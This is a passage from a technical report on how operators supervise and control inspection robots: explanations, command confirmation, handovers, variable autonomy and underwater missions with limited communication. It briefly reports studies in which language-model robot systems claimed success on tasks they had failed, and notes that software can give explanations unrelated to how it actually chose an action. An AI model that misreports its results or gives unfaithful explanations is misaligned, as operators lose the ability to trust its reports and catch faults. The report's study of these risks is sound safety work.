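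The researchers then trained software to keep its description of the scene, its reasons and its actions consistent. When they edited unusual hazards into scenes, the software responded better than a leading existing model. However, they point out that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but cannot prove it, because software could write a consistent explanation while choosing its action in some other way.

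*Do What You Say* (2025) concerns a more visible gap, between a robot's written plan and the physical result of its actions. An operator can notice if the lineside robot announces a stop at post 14 and rolls past it, but cannot see whether a robot that turns left did so because of the puddle.

Faithful explanations are easier to produce for the many robots that follow a behaviour tree, a diagram of checks and actions that the software works through in a set order. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) presents a method for calculating explanations from the tree itself. The method changes recorded values, such as the battery level, and reruns the logic to find which changes would have led to a different decision. The lineside robot could then report that it turned back because its battery was at 28%, and that it would have continued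 at 30%.

To test the method, the researchers changed one starting condition and asked why the robot's behaviour had changed. The method's explanations included the true cause in all 687 randomly generated cases and all 196 runs of a simulated memory exercise. Two language models with the same information about the exercise found the true cause in 6% to 53% of cases, depending on the model and the instructions. The smaller model usually cited at least one variable that did not exist.

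The perfect score depends on the robot's decisions being fully predictable and the model of its surroundings being accurate. The method also averaged almost ten explanations per question in the memory exercise, and gave as many as 37. An operator would need software to select the most relevant ones, and a poor selection could leave out the explanation that mattered.

Love, Gebellí and colleagues (2026), in *HEXAR*, tested a real home-assistance robot in situations with known causes, such as obstacles or a charging cable that disabled navigation. They compared three ways of answering 180 questions:

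| Method | Found the true cause | Included false information |
|---|---|---|
| One language model reads all the logs | 73% | 28% |
| Separate explainers cover each part of the robot, and a language model combines their answers | 92% | 32% |
| Software selects the one relevant explainer | 97% | 7% |

Combining every explainer's answer usually included the true cause but often added a false one. When the robot was on its charger, for example, the combined answer correctly listed the charger as a cause but also wrongly listed the robot's plan. On an inspection, an engineer might waste an afternoon correcting a sound plan.

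Both studies used language models small enough to run on a local computer. The best models of late 2026 would probably do better, but a team would have to test this on its own robot by creating known faults and checking the answers, as Love and colleagues did.

The reasons MIRIAM gives come from an expert's account of the vehicle's behaviour, not from its software. The developers consider this an advantage because the method works with any control system, including a neural network. If the vehicle follows written rules, the expert may know them and give the real reason. If a neural network controls it, the expert can only infer a reason from what the vehicle does, and MIRIAM will repeat that inference with a confidence label.

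*A Layered View of LLM Support in Underwater Robotics* (Celi, Zacchini and Ferri, 2026), a paper from a NATO centre, proposes using language models to summarise a vehicle's status, put events in order and rank possible faults, but not to control the vehicle. For example, a sensor program may restart, the acoustic link may weaken and the vehicle may briefly lose its measurement of speed over the seabed. Each problem is manageable, but the operator needs to know which came first. Celi and colleagues warn that language models have difficulty with cause and timing, which this task requires them to work out. They report no experiment, but suggest measuring whether such help shortens diagnosis.

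*A Collaborative Reasoning Framework for Anomaly Diagnostics in Underwater Robotics* (2025) describes a system that discusses faults with the operator. When a fault is new, the operator supplies context in a long exchange. When a similar fault occurs later, the system proposes the earlier cause and asks for brief confirmation. This saves time, but an operator who has confirmed the same cause ten times may not look closely when a different fault produces the same symptoms.

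### Catching errors or reassuring the operator

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports an experiment in which people checked facts with help from an AI assistant, on cases where the AI was relatively unsure. Some saw only the evidence the assistant had found. When the assistant's own judgement was correct, they were right 79% of the time, compared with 71% for people without help. When its judgement was wrong, they were right 64% of the time, not significantly different from 62% without help. Other forms of assistance helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong, because people relied on the AI too much. Overall accuracy therefore did not improve with these forms.

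Checking facts is not the same as supervising a robot, but the result suggests that a robot's messages should include evidence the operator can check. Suppose a robot reports "Stuck in mud" when its wheel has come off its axle. The operator would be more likely to realise this if the message were "Left wheel has turned 40 times, position unchanged", with a picture of the wheel.

The robot experiments give only partial support for explanations as a safety measure. None of them tested whether people would notice a false explanation during an inspection. A team could include a few false explanations in its own trials. Until it does, it should probably not count explanations as protection in the safety case, even if operators like them.

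### IEEE 7001's levels of transparency

IEEE 7001 is a standard from the engineering organisation IEEE that makes transparency something an assessor can test. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe it in draft. It sets levels from 0 to 5 separately for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. These are shortened versions of the draft levels for two of the groups, as they apply to robots:

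| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual explains how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual is an interactive visualisation or simulation | A log records sensor readings, commands and movements, with times |
| 3 | The robot can explain what it has just done | The log follows an existing standard and includes major decisions |
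| 4 | The robot can answer "what would you do if...?" | The log includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | The designers also supply tools for viewing the log |

The levels for users, unlike those for investigators, do not build on each other, so a robot could answer "why" questions without having an interactive manual. A developer can use the levels to assess a finished robot or to write requirements for a new one. Winfield and colleagues recommend assessing ethical risks to choose the levels, and expect safety-critical systems to need higher ones.

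A system complies if it reaches level 1 for just one group, so a robot with a suitable manual and no log could qualify. Winfield and colleagues therefore consider a bare claim of compliance misleading. A buyer should ask for the level in each group.

The draft defines transparency as the transfer of "honest" information, which excludes anything false or deceptive, but the test for each level is whether the required feature is present. An assessor who only pressed the "why" button and read a sensible answer might pass a robot whose explanations were often wrong. Winfield and colleagues also cite evidence that explanations can make people overconfident in a system.

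The investigators' log could help an assessor check the robot's explanations. If the robot reports that it stopped for an obstacle, the sensor readings should show one. The reasons recorded at level 4 are weaker evidence, because the software that explains the robot's actions to the operator may also have written them. For the lineside robot, an assessor could put a branch on the route, ask the robot why it stopped, then remove the branch and see whether the robot stops there again.

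## What the operator tells the robot, and how control changes hands

An operator can give a robot a whole mission in one sentence or steer it movement by movement. Broad instructions take less of the operator's time, but the robot has to fill in more for itself, and it may not choose what the operator had in mind. This table runs from the broadest instruction to the narrowest, for a robot in an industrial pump room:

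| Instruction | Example | What the robot works out | A possible misunderstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission plan | Inspect the pump room by noon | Route, order, viewpoints, what to skip if time runs short | It skips the item the operator cared about most |
| List of inspection points | Photograph valves 2, 5 and 9 | Route and camera angles | It photographs a valve from the side that hides the leak |
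| Spoken or typed command | "Check the far valve again" | Which valve, what to check and when | It goes to the wrong valve |
| Waypoint | Go to this spot on the map | Path, speed and which way to face | The map has drifted, so the spot is now behind a pipe |
| Joystick | Push forward | Almost nothing | The joystick is controlling the arm, not the wheels |
| Stop | Press the button | How to brake and whether to hold its position | The operator expects the power to go off, but the robot only pauses |

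A spoken command could go almost anywhere in the table, because people can say "inspect the room" or "left a bit".

Operators of underwater vehicles have traditionally written a list of waypoints before each dive. *On Mixed Initiative Planning and Control* (2015) proposed giving the vehicles goals instead, to reduce the mental load on an operator supervising several. *Human-Machine Interfaces for Subsea Telerobotics* (2024), a survey, also describes an intermediate approach, where the operator supplies cues, such as a feature to look for, and the vehicle plans around them.

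An instruction can be unclear because it has too little detail or too much. *Distill* (2026) uses the example of telling a household robot to "clean the spill", which leaves out whether to use a mop or a rag. But if the user specifies every step and someone has moved the mop, the robot cannot tell which steps the user cared about and which it may change. Similarly, an operator who sends a robot to an exact spot to photograph a valve may not care about the spot. If scaffolding blocks it, the robot needs to know whether another viewpoint would do. The operator would tell it more by asking it to "show whether the valve is open" than by giving it a set of coordinates.

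In *Human-Robot Cooperation in Surface Inspection Aerial Missions*, Molina, Frau and colleagues give the operator of an inspection drone separate commands to pause, continue and abort. Pausing and aborting need separate commands because a paused drone is still hovering and using its battery.

### From an ambiguous order to an approved plan

Confirmation catches many misunderstandings before the robot moves. The robot restates the instruction as a plan, and the operator approves, edits or rejects it.

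The restatement is useful only if the software hasn't guessed missing details without telling the operator. In *OrbitTAMP* (2026), which concerns spacecraft, a language model uses the operator's words to fill in a form, with instructions to extract only what the operator stated and leave the other fields blank. The blanks show what somebody still has to decide. The interface in *Adaptive Obstacle-Aware Task Assignment and Planning for Heterogeneous Robot Teaming* (2025) asks follow-up questions. If the operator says "get that robot over there to handle it", it asks which robot and where, then displays its interpretation for approval.

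Suppose the pump room has valve 2 by the door, valve 5 in the middle and valve 9 against the back wall. The robot is at the door. It checked valves 2 and 5 this morning and valve 9 last week. The operator types "check the far valve again".

| Part of the order | Possible meanings | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| "Far" | Valve 9, or the farther of the two it checked today | Asks |
| "Again" | Repeat this morning's check or last week's | The same question settles this |
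| "Check" | Photograph the handle, read the gauge or look for leaks | Proposes whatever it did last time |
| Time, not stated | Now or after the current task | Proposes now, because it is idle |

One question removes most of the doubt. The robot shows pictures of valves 5 and 9 and asks which one the operator means. The operator chooses valve 9, and the robot proposes a plan:

1. Walk 22 metres to valve 9 along the left-hand aisle.
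2. Photograph the handle and the gauge from last week's position.
3. Return to the door with at least 30% of the battery left.

The operator wanted the check because someone had reported a drip, but the order did not mention it. After seeing the plan, the operator adds a step to photograph the floor under the valve. The robot then finds that the left-hand aisle has been closed since last week. It refuses that route, explains why, and suggests the right-hand aisle, which takes four minutes longer. The operator approves the revised plan, and the robot sets off.

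The approval should cover only that plan. If the right-hand aisle closes too, the robot should stop and ask again. An operator should not be able to send a robot into a closed area just by repeating the order. Molina and colleagues let their drones reject orders that conflict with safety goals.

A robot should ask a question when an order is unclear and refuse when the order is impossible. *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) scores an order's clarity separately from its chance of success. "Check the far valve" is unclear but easy, so the robot should ask for clarification. "Photograph valve 9 from above" is clear, but a robot with a low camera can't do it, even if the operator explains further.

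A long plan takes time to read, so the order of its steps matters. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) describes an experiment in which people tried to work out what a warehouse robot was doing as they read its plan piece by piece. When the most informative steps came first, they were right 85% of the time after reading a fifth of the plan, or about two actions. With one simpler ordering they needed half the plan, and with another nearly all of it. For the pump room, "photograph valve 9" should therefore come before "walk 22 metres". But recognising a plan is easier than checking it, and the part the operator has not read could send the robot down a closed aisle.

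*SHRIMP* (2026) lets users break a plan into basic steps, watch it in simulation and revise it. A user study found that the interactive steps improved users' sense of control and the system's transparency, but neither measures how many bad plans users would catch. Operators can start to approve routine orders without thinking, so it is probably best to save detailed confirmation for orders that are ambiguous, unusual or hard to undo. A stop command should never need confirmation.

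### The Hector and Heriot-Watt interfaces

Fabian and von Stryk (2023), in *Hector UI*, describe an interface from the Technical University of Darmstadt for rescue and inspection robots. It has been used with wheeled, tracked and walking machines, including Spot. The screen combines a three-dimensional view of the robot's surroundings with camera pictures and a control panel, and offers three levels of control:

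- **Supervisory control.** The robot carries out a mission while the operator watches its task list and planned path. The operator can pause, stop, skip a task or go back to the previous one. Any change that the mission software does not support requires halting the mission first.
- **High-level control.** The operator gives single actions, such as moving to a waypoint. A "look at" tool takes a point and a direction, and the robot works out how to position its arm to inspect that point from that side.
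- **Direct control.** The operator drives the robot or moves its arm with a gamepad.

The gamepad's sticks do different things in driving mode and in arm mode. On several occasions, an operator who thought the gamepad was controlling the arm drove the robot into something, though the collisions were minor. Fabian and von Stryk gave arm control its own colour scheme, which changes the look of the whole interface. They do not report whether the mistakes stopped.

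The interface also shows the operator how old each camera picture is. Its on-screen stop button uses an ordinary network connection, and Fabian and von Stryk warn against relying on it in critical situations because the command may not get through. The robots' physical emergency stops work independently of the software.

The team used the interface or its predecessor in several competitions and won two for industrial inspection. This is good evidence that trained people can work with it under pressure, although the robots and operators also contributed to those wins, and the interface was not compared with another.

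Heriot-Watt's tool for underwater vehicles concentrates on specifying a mission, whereas Hector is most detailed about running one. *Supporting Explainable Planning and Human-Aware Mission Specification for Underwater Robots* (Lindsay, Ramírez-Duque and colleagues, 2025) describes a chat assistant that helps the operator define the tasks. Planning software then produces a plan, and the tool explains it and lets the operator explore alternatives. For example, an operator who wonders why the vehicle leaves the north pipe until last could compare that plan with one that starts there. The tool is still in development, and Lindsay and colleagues illustrate it with a walkthrough rather than a test of whether it helps operators specify better missions.

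### How often language models get orders wrong

Robot makers have begun to replace menus and programming with conversation. Boston Dynamics' *Tools for Your To Do List with Spot and Gemini Robotics* describes engineers giving Spot's tasks to a Google model in everyday language instead of programming each step. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* shows a newer model directing Spot to fetch a snack. These demonstrations show what is possible, but an inspection company also needs to know how often such systems make mistakes.

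Published success rates vary widely with the task. In *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface* (2025), five models each received 50 commands for industrial machines and carried out 90% to 98% of them correctly. GPT-5 did no better than its smaller versions. The most common error was a missing minus sign, which turns a decrease into an increase. One model interpreted "drop" as "set", so a command to lower a motor's speed by 5 became a command to set it to 5.

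*LMPVC and Policy Bank* (2025) reports that a voice-controlled industrial arm completed 39 of 50 commands, or 78%. It twice misinterpreted "back the other way", apparently confusing a return to its earlier direction with moving backwards. *Precise Robot Command Understanding Using Grammar-Constrained Large Language Models* (2026) used a stricter test, in which the structured command had to match the reference exactly. A language model did this for 36% of instructions, and a version that also used a grammar of permitted commands did so for 48%.

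*Interpretable Robot Control via Structured Behavior Trees and Large Language Models* (2025) tested real robots in 20 scenarios, with 10 runs of each. The system interpreted 93% of commands correctly, chose the right software module for 92% and carried out 95%. The reported overall success rate is 96%, higher than the rate for any single stage. This should be impossible if a run needs every stage to succeed, so the stage figures are probably safer to rely on.

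Software can reject some bad commands. The system in *An LLM-powered Natural-to-Robotic Language Translation Framework with Correctness Guarantees* (2025) checks that a program follows the rules of the robot's command language before running it. This check catches a missing parameter, but it would accept "set speed to 5" even if 5 were the wrong speed. An operator would be more likely to catch that mistake if the confirmation showed the old and new values side by side.

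*A Cognitive Architecture for Shared Autonomy in AUV Operations* (Ellis, Tran and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant test for inspection. Its system assesses whether an underwater vehicle has the equipment for a mission, drafts a plan that the operator can edit, and asks the operator to approve or correct each action. The team tried three language models that run on a laptop. One mission was to map a structure in three dimensions. A harder one added finding the structure's anodes (metal blocks that protect it from corrosion) and testing them, which requires an arm.

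| Test | Llama3 | Qwen2.5 | GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised that a vehicle without an arm could do only part of the harder mission | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| The same, without a list of what the mission requires | 40% | 0% | 40% |
| Plans that would complete the mapping mission | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Plans that would complete the harder mission | 0% | 0% | 40% |

Without the list, the models often classified the vehicle as fully capable of a job that needed an arm it did not have. A database of equipment and requirements largely fixed this for GPT-OSS, but most of its plans for the harder mission would still have failed. Each figure comes from only five runs, so even the 100% scores are weak evidence of reliability. A model that failed 45% of the time would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding in all five.

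Ellis and colleagues then ran one good mapping plan in a simulation with no faults. GPT-OSS called the four necessary actions without correction. On average, Qwen2.5 called 7.4 actions and needed a person to correct it 3.4 times. An operator supervising Qwen2.5 would have little time for anything else. The test did not include currents, broken sensors or murky water. Larger models would probably make fewer mistakes, but they also need to be tested with the phrases operators normally use.

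A robot may also misreport whether it has finished. *From Language to Action* (2026) tested models on simulated tasks, and every model that failed at least once reported success on some of its failures. The one model that never failed took 30 to 150 seconds per request. The pump-room robot should therefore return a photograph of valve 9 that shows the valve's label, not just the message "done".

Celi and colleagues point out that changing an underwater mission usually means choosing among a few feasible alternatives. A language model could explain those alternatives, with established planning software checking them and the operator making the choice. This arrangement seems a better use of current models than letting them compose commands freely, because a misunderstanding would then lead to a poor choice among workable plans.

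### The steps of a handover

A handover is the transfer of control between robot and operator, in either direction. Suppose the pump-room robot finds a hose across the aisle and cannot tell whether it can step over it. A careful handover would go as follows:

1. **Trigger.** The robot detects that it cannot continue. In other cases, the operator decides to take over.
2. **Warning.** The robot stops, alerts the operator and states how long it can wait.
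3. **Information.** The screen shows the hose, the robot's position, what it was about to do, the video delay and what the joystick will control.
4. **Acceptance.** The operator does something deliberate, such as holding down a button. Knocking the joystick should not count.
5. **Confirmation.** The screen shows that the operator has control, and the robot stops following its own plan.
6. **No acceptance.** The robot stays in a safe state and alerts someone else.

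The robot should normally stop before it warns anyone. If an operator needs 20 seconds to take control, as in the early trials on inland vessels, a robot moving at 0.5 m/s would travel 10 metres in that time.

When Molina and colleagues' drone encounters a problem, it instead hovers while a window on the operator's screen explains the problem and offers a short list of responses, with the most likely first. For poor visibility, the choices are to turn on the lights and continue, or to abort and land. If nobody answers within a set time, such as 45 seconds, the drone continues the mission.

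If the operator doesn't answer a request for help, the drone's response should depend on the problem. Continuing might be acceptable if the drone only needs help classifying a mark on a wall, provided that it flags the mark for later review. The flag matters because the drone's software classified 88.5% of cracks correctly but only 49.5% of holes. Continuing would be a bad response to losing its position, which also triggers a request for help.

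Returning control to the robot needs the same care. The operator may have walked it over the hose and halfway to valve 9, or turned it round to look at something else. Before it takes over, the robot should work out where it is, show what it will do next and wait for the operator's approval. Otherwise it may go back over the hose to resume its old route.

### Who should decide when to switch

Variable autonomy lets control pass between the operator and the robot during a mission. In the simplest version, only the operator can switch. Chiou (2017), in *Flexible Robotic Control via Co-operation*, found that people completed a simulated driving course better when they could switch between a joystick and autonomous navigation than when they had only one of the two. Participants used this option very differently. One switched 37 times, taking over briefly at sharp corners where he thought the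 robot drove badly.

Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, tested whether software should be able to switch too. Their software calculates how fast the robot would be moving towards its goal if nothing were in the way, and subtracts its actual speed. It then smooths the difference so that a momentary pause does not count:

new average = 0.06 × latest difference + 0.94 × previous average

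In the first version, control switched whenever the average passed 0.07 m/s. The largest possible difference was 0.1 m/s, so a robot that had been driving perfectly and then got stuck would trigger a switch after 20 readings. This version switched far too often in a pilot test. The researchers replaced the fixed threshold with more gradual rules and prevented the software from switching while the robot was reversing, because someone was probably trying to free it.

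Sixteen people then drove a simulated robot through a maze and back. In one area, false sensor readings disrupted the robot's navigation. In another, participants had to compare pictures of rotated objects, which distracted them from driving. Whenever the software switched control, an alarm sounded, a synthetic voice announced the new mode and a notice appeared on the screen.

| | Only the operator switches | Either can switch | Only the software switches |
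|---|---|---|---|
| Average driving time | 419 seconds | 374 seconds | 392 seconds |
| Workload, rated by participants out of 100 | 44 | 33 | 29 |
| Switches per run | 10.4 | 13.6 | 3.1 |

Times were fastest when either the operator or the software could switch, and the differences in collisions were not statistically significant. But the operator-only runs came from Chiou's experiment seven months earlier, so the same people had more practice by the time they tried the new software. When either side could switch, the software made on average only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches, and for four participants it made none. So few switches are unlikely to account for the 45 seconds saved. The lower workload may have come partly from knowing that the software would step in. One participant said that if he neglected the robot, "at least it will do something meaningful". That reassurance can also lead operators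 to stop watching the robot.

The second experiment used a real robot in a university building and varied the order of the conditions, which makes it the fairer test. Twelve people searched three areas, including two offices, for hazard signs and for stuffed animals that represented casualties. A box that was not on the map narrowed one doorway, shiny surfaces interfered with the laser, and one office had a weak radio signal. After each area, participants marked what they had found on a floor plan.

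| | Joystick only | Only the operator switches | Either can switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average driving time | 366 seconds | 328 seconds | 350 seconds |
| Workload, rated by participants out of 100 | 39 | 26 | 30 |
| Switches per run | None | 9.1 | 15.1 |

Operators who could switch control themselves were significantly faster than those with only a joystick. When the software could also switch control, the average time fell between the other two averages and did not differ significantly from either.

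Chiou and colleagues attribute this mainly to conflicts over control. Some operators drove closer to a hazard sign to read it, or manoeuvred slowly through the narrowed doorway. The software detected only that the robot was not making progress towards its goal, so it switched to autonomous driving, and the operators switched back. The switch counts are consistent with this explanation. The software made 3.4 switches per run, and operators made about 11.7, compared with 9.1 when only they could switch. A pause of a couple of seconds after each switch was too short to prevent the conflict.

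Runs in which the software made more switches also took longer. The conflicts may have slowed people down, or the software may have stepped in more often for people who were already struggling. With twelve participants, the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

The conflict matters particularly in inspection, because operators often leave the planned route to look more closely at something. Software that measures progress towards the next waypoint would rate a careful look at a crack as bad driving. Chiou and colleagues suggest giving the software more information about what the operator is trying to do, having it explain each switch of control, and letting the two sides negotiate. An operator could then refuse a handover in the middle of a manoeuvre, while the software could insist on one in a critical situation.

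It seems sensible to let an inspection robot's software stop the robot without permission but require the operator's permission before driving it. A needless stop delays the robot by a few seconds in most places, but a robot that drives off while its operator is steering round a pipe could hit the pipe. Software that can take control would be most useful when the operator has collapsed or lost the radio link, but neither experiment tested those cases. The operator couldn't answer a request in either case, so the robot would need a plan that the operator had approved before it set out.

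## Underwater inspection, where the link is slow or absent

An underwater robot may be out of contact with its operator for a whole inspection. Seawater absorbs radio waves within a short distance, so a submerged robot has no GPS or mobile signal. It may be able to communicate through a cable, by sound, or by light over short distances. The link limits how closely a person can supervise the robot. If the hazard analysis shows that a task needs closer supervision than the link allows, the developer has to improve the link or change the task.

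Operators on a ship usually inspect equipment on the seabed with a remotely operated vehicle (ROV), according to the trade magazine JPT. A cable carries live video to the pilot and commands to the vehicle, so the pilot can supervise every movement. But the cable can snag on the structure, especially among the piles of a pier.

Without a cable, an underwater robot has to communicate by sound or light. In the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Investing in autonomous*, Kvangardsnes, a project manager at the energy company Equinor, says sound has a range of about 1 km and compares its capacity to that of an old-fashioned text message. Light carries much more data, but only over about 50 metres.

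| Link | What it carries | Supervision it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Cable | Live video and continuous commands | A pilot drives the vehicle, or watches and steps in |
| Light | Video while the vehicle is close to a receiver | A person watches it dock or examine one spot |
| Sound | Short messages | A person follows its progress and can order an abort |
| None | Nothing until the vehicle surfaces or docks | A person approves the plan and later reviews the results |

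### Delay and capacity

Sound travels through seawater at about 1,500 metres a second, so a message takes 2 seconds to cover 3 km. Given the range Kvangardsnes reports, a link that long would need relays or a more powerful modem. A question and its answer would take at least 4 seconds, during which a robot moving at 0.5 m/s travels 2 metres. An operator could work with that delay if the robot moved slowly.

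The link's capacity is the more serious limit. A 1 MB image contains 8 million bits, so at an illustrative 10,000 bits a second it takes 800 seconds to send, or just over 13 minutes. In that time, a robot moving at 0.5 m/s could travel 400 metres. In a four-hour dive, the link could carry 18 such images if it carried nothing else.

An acoustic stop command needs only a few bits, so it would reach the robot about 2 seconds after the operator sent it. But the operator has no live picture to show when to send it, so the command is most useful for dangers the operator can see from the surface, such as a boat approaching the pier.

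### Supervising before, during and after the dive

With a slow link, most of the supervision happens before the robot enters the water, when the operator approves the plan and a set of abort rules. Each rule specifies a condition the robot can measure, what the robot should do, and how long it should try before doing something else. An operator can check a rule like "If the battery falls below 25%, leave by the east side and surface inside the marker buoys" against a chart, while "Surface if there is a problem" is too vague.

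During the dive, the robot can report its state in very little data. The vehicles in Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues, in *A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour*, chose among six behaviours, such as surveying, holding position and avoiding an obstacle. Three bits are enough to identify one of six. A message for the pier mission might contain:

| Item | Bits |
|---|---|
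| Which of the two robots | 1 |
| Pile number, up to 256 piles | 8 |
| Depth, in steps of 10 cm | 8 |
| Current behaviour | 3 |
| Battery percentage | 7 |
| Fault code, up to 32 codes | 5 |

That makes 32 bits, not counting addressing and error checks. Software on shore can turn those bits into a sentence. The 1 MB image is 250,000 times as large.

The robot can report normal progress in a message like this while its camera photographs only mud on its lens. If the operator discovers the mud only after recovery, the dive is wasted. A 20 kB picture takes 16 seconds to send, so the robot could send one from the first pile and wait for approval before going on to the others.

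Echoes, engine noise and obstructions also cause messages to be lost. Suppose the robot reports once a minute and one message in five fails to arrive, at random. If the operator treats three missing messages in a row as a lost link, a four-hour dive will produce about 1.5 false alarms. Waiting for five in a row reduces this to one false alarm every 16 or 17 dives, but delays the alarm for a real failure by two minutes. In practice, losses are less evenly spread, because a robot behind a row of concrete piles may be silent for ten minutes. The plan should mark the places where the operator can expect silence.

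Operators may also abort a mission that is going well because valid behaviour can confuse them, as Gavriilidis and colleagues warn. A vehicle that turns back to avoid an obstacle may look lost to someone who sees only its position. A tool like MIRIAM could help by answering operators' questions, if the link can carry the data those answers need.

After the dive, the operator or an analyst reviews the images and the log. The review can reveal a missed pile or a rule that triggered too late, but by then the only remedy is another dive.

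### Decisions the vehicle makes alone

Four problems need an abort rule on almost any dive without a cable. This table gives possible rules for a robot that people collect from the surface:

| Problem | First response | Safe state | When that state is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost link | Continue the approved plan for a set time, then go to the pick-up area | Afloat in the pick-up area | A boat has entered the area and nobody can warn the robot |
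| Low battery | Go to the pick-up area by the approved route | Afloat, with lights and a radio beacon on | The current carries it into a shipping channel |
| Lost position | Stop and look for a recognisable marker | Afloat, after checking for clear water above | A hull or deck is overhead |
| Entanglement | Stop the thrusters, open the gripper and try once to back out | Thrusters off, sound beacon on, waiting for recovery | A diver arrives while the robot can still move |

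A lost link may be the least urgent of the four. Silence alone is no reason to abandon a plan if the operator approved all of it on the assumption that there would be no contact. Silence matters much more if the plan relied on the operator to keep boats away.

A fixed battery percentage is a poor trigger for turning back because the energy needed to return depends on distance and current. Suppose a robot with a four-hour battery is 120 metres from the pick-up area and swims at 0.25 m/s. In still water it gets back in 8 minutes. Against a current of 0.15 m/s, it moves at only 0.10 m/s over the seabed and needs 20 minutes. If it turns back with 10% of its battery left, or 24 minutes at a steady rate of use, it arrives with 4 minutes of power to hold its position until a boat comes. Against a current of 0.25 m/s it makes no progress, so the plan also needs to set a maximum current.

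If a robot's position estimate drifts by 1% of the distance travelled, it will be off by 5 metres after 500 metres, which may be more than the gap between two piles. The robot could correct the estimate by finding a numbered tag on a pile. If it cannot find one, it cannot use its map to tell where surfacing is safe, because it cannot locate itself on the map. An upward-facing sonar can detect a hull or a deck without the map.

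When a robot is tangled in rope or fishing line, running its thrusters or floating upwards can tighten the tangle. The safest choice is usually to stop and wait, although a diver may then have to free the robot. The robot's rules therefore need an order of priority. Otherwise, a tangled robot may restart its thrusters to try to surface when its battery runs low.

Surfacing is a common default because it restores radio and GPS and makes the robot easier to collect. It is dangerous under boats and in busy channels, and may be impossible under ice. The British research vehicle Autosub2 never returned from a dive beneath an Antarctic ice shelf in 2005. In a storm, a vehicle on the surface may be harder to recover than one on the seabed, but resting on the seabed is not always acceptable, for example on coral.

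IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) contains the adopted code for autonomous ships, which includes rules on fallback states, similar to safe states. Depending on the risk assessment, a ship may need more than one independent fallback state available at any time, and being in one should not create an intolerable risk. By the same standard, a submersible could not have "always surface" as its only rule.

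### Divers, boats and the pier

The pier mission from the Manchester workshop combines most of these difficulties in a small area. Two robots work among the piles for up to four hours, and a deck overhead may block the GPS signal and prevent them from surfacing. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* notes that conditions differ between inshore and offshore sites, so a successful trial in open water would not show how the robots behave in a harbour.

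The robots are meant to do work that divers do now, but they may not replace divers completely. Divers clear marine growth, take photographs and measurements, run tests and sometimes collect samples. The description of the workshop's robots does not include clearing growth or taking samples, so a diver may still have to visit the same pier. The simplest way to protect the diver is to schedule the diver and the robots on different days.

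An operator's approval can also go out of date during the dive. The water may be empty when the operator approves the plan at nine o'clock but have a diver in it at eleven. One solution is for the robots to continue only while they receive an "area clear" message every two minutes. If a message does not arrive, they stop and hold their position. This is safer than relying on a stop command, because they also stop if the link breaks. However, at 0.2 m/s a robot can travel 24 metres in two minutes, far enough to reach a diver who enters the water just after a message. The robots would still need to detect people, move slowly and limit their grip, and someone on the pier would have to keep divers out.

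The gripper makes the safe state harder to choose. A robot that holds on to a pile can resist the current without using its thrusters, but it may damage weak timber or trap a diver's hand. If the gripper opens when the power fails, the robot lets go and may drift towards boats. Opening seems better where divers may be present, if the robot is buoyant and a boat is ready to collect it. The pier robot's ratings showed that nobody can veto a grip during the dive, so the developer has to make this choice beforehand.

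A workable plan might require the robots to:

- stay below the deepest keel expected at low tide until they reach the pick-up area
- rise slowly there, one at a time, with their lights on and sonar checking the water above
- stop and wait if the sonar detects a hull, while they have enough battery to do so
- turn off their thrusters and gripper before anyone touches them, with a switch that prevents a remote restart

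The waiting rule needs a second pick-up area, because a boat may stay in the first for longer than the battery lasts.

### Vehicles on the seabed and operators on shore

Some companies now leave inspection vehicles under water between missions. Hydrone-R, made by the Italian contractor Saipem, works at Equinor's Njord field off Norway under a ten-year contract signed in 2019. *Saipem's Underwater Drone Carries Out Autonomous Survey at Njord Field* (Marine Technology News, February 2026) reported that the vehicle had surveyed an area of Arctic coral without a cable or a support ship.

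The vehicle has spent more than 500 days on the seabed, including 240 in a row, and completed hundreds of missions at Njord, according to Ocean Science & Technology's *Underwater Drone Completes Autonomous Mission in Norway’s Arctic Coral Area*. At the end of 2025 it supported work on a well while waves reached 12.5 metres, too high for a conventional large ROV to have operated.

This is good evidence that a vehicle can stay and work under water for months, but weaker evidence of safety, because days on the seabed include time when the vehicle is not moving. A safety case would also need the number of aborted missions, unplanned recoveries and contacts with equipment. Such a vehicle also needs a safe state under water, such as its dock. If this one had surfaced in the storm's 12.5-metre waves, a ship would have struggled to collect it.

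Other projects are at an earlier stage. In June 2026, Marine Technology News' *PXGEO Secures Equinor Deal for Autonomous Subsea Inspection Trials* described a one-year agreement to test a Saab Sabertooth, which will dock and inspect equipment by itself using sonar and cameras. The first trial is close to shore, where recovery should be easier.

Equinor also considered a resident drone for its Snøhvit field, where the pipeline to land is about 195 km long, but the field's owners have not gone ahead with it. Kvangardsnes points out that an underwater communication network is expensive. If each acoustic station covered 1 km of pipe in each direction, continuous contact along the pipeline would require about 98 stations. A cheaper design would have stations only at docks and a few checkpoints, and the drone would be out of contact between them.

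Moving the operators of cabled vehicles to shore is a different case, because they can still receive live video. In a 2025 study commissioned by the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority, the research institute SINTEF concluded that control from land does not fundamentally change how companies assess the condition of their equipment. It found benefits for emissions and the working environment, but also challenges with communication quality and access to tools, and a need for robust procedures. It recommended strengthening training and choosing the arrangement according to how critical the operation is. This suggests that control of routine surveys could move ashore before control of delicate repairs.

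One person could read short messages from many submerged vehicles, since each needs only a few bits a minute. Recovery may limit the fleet to fewer vehicles. If one boat takes two hours to collect a vehicle and two vehicles surface together, the second has to stay afloat and visible for up to four hours. Fleet size should therefore depend on the number of boats as well as operators.

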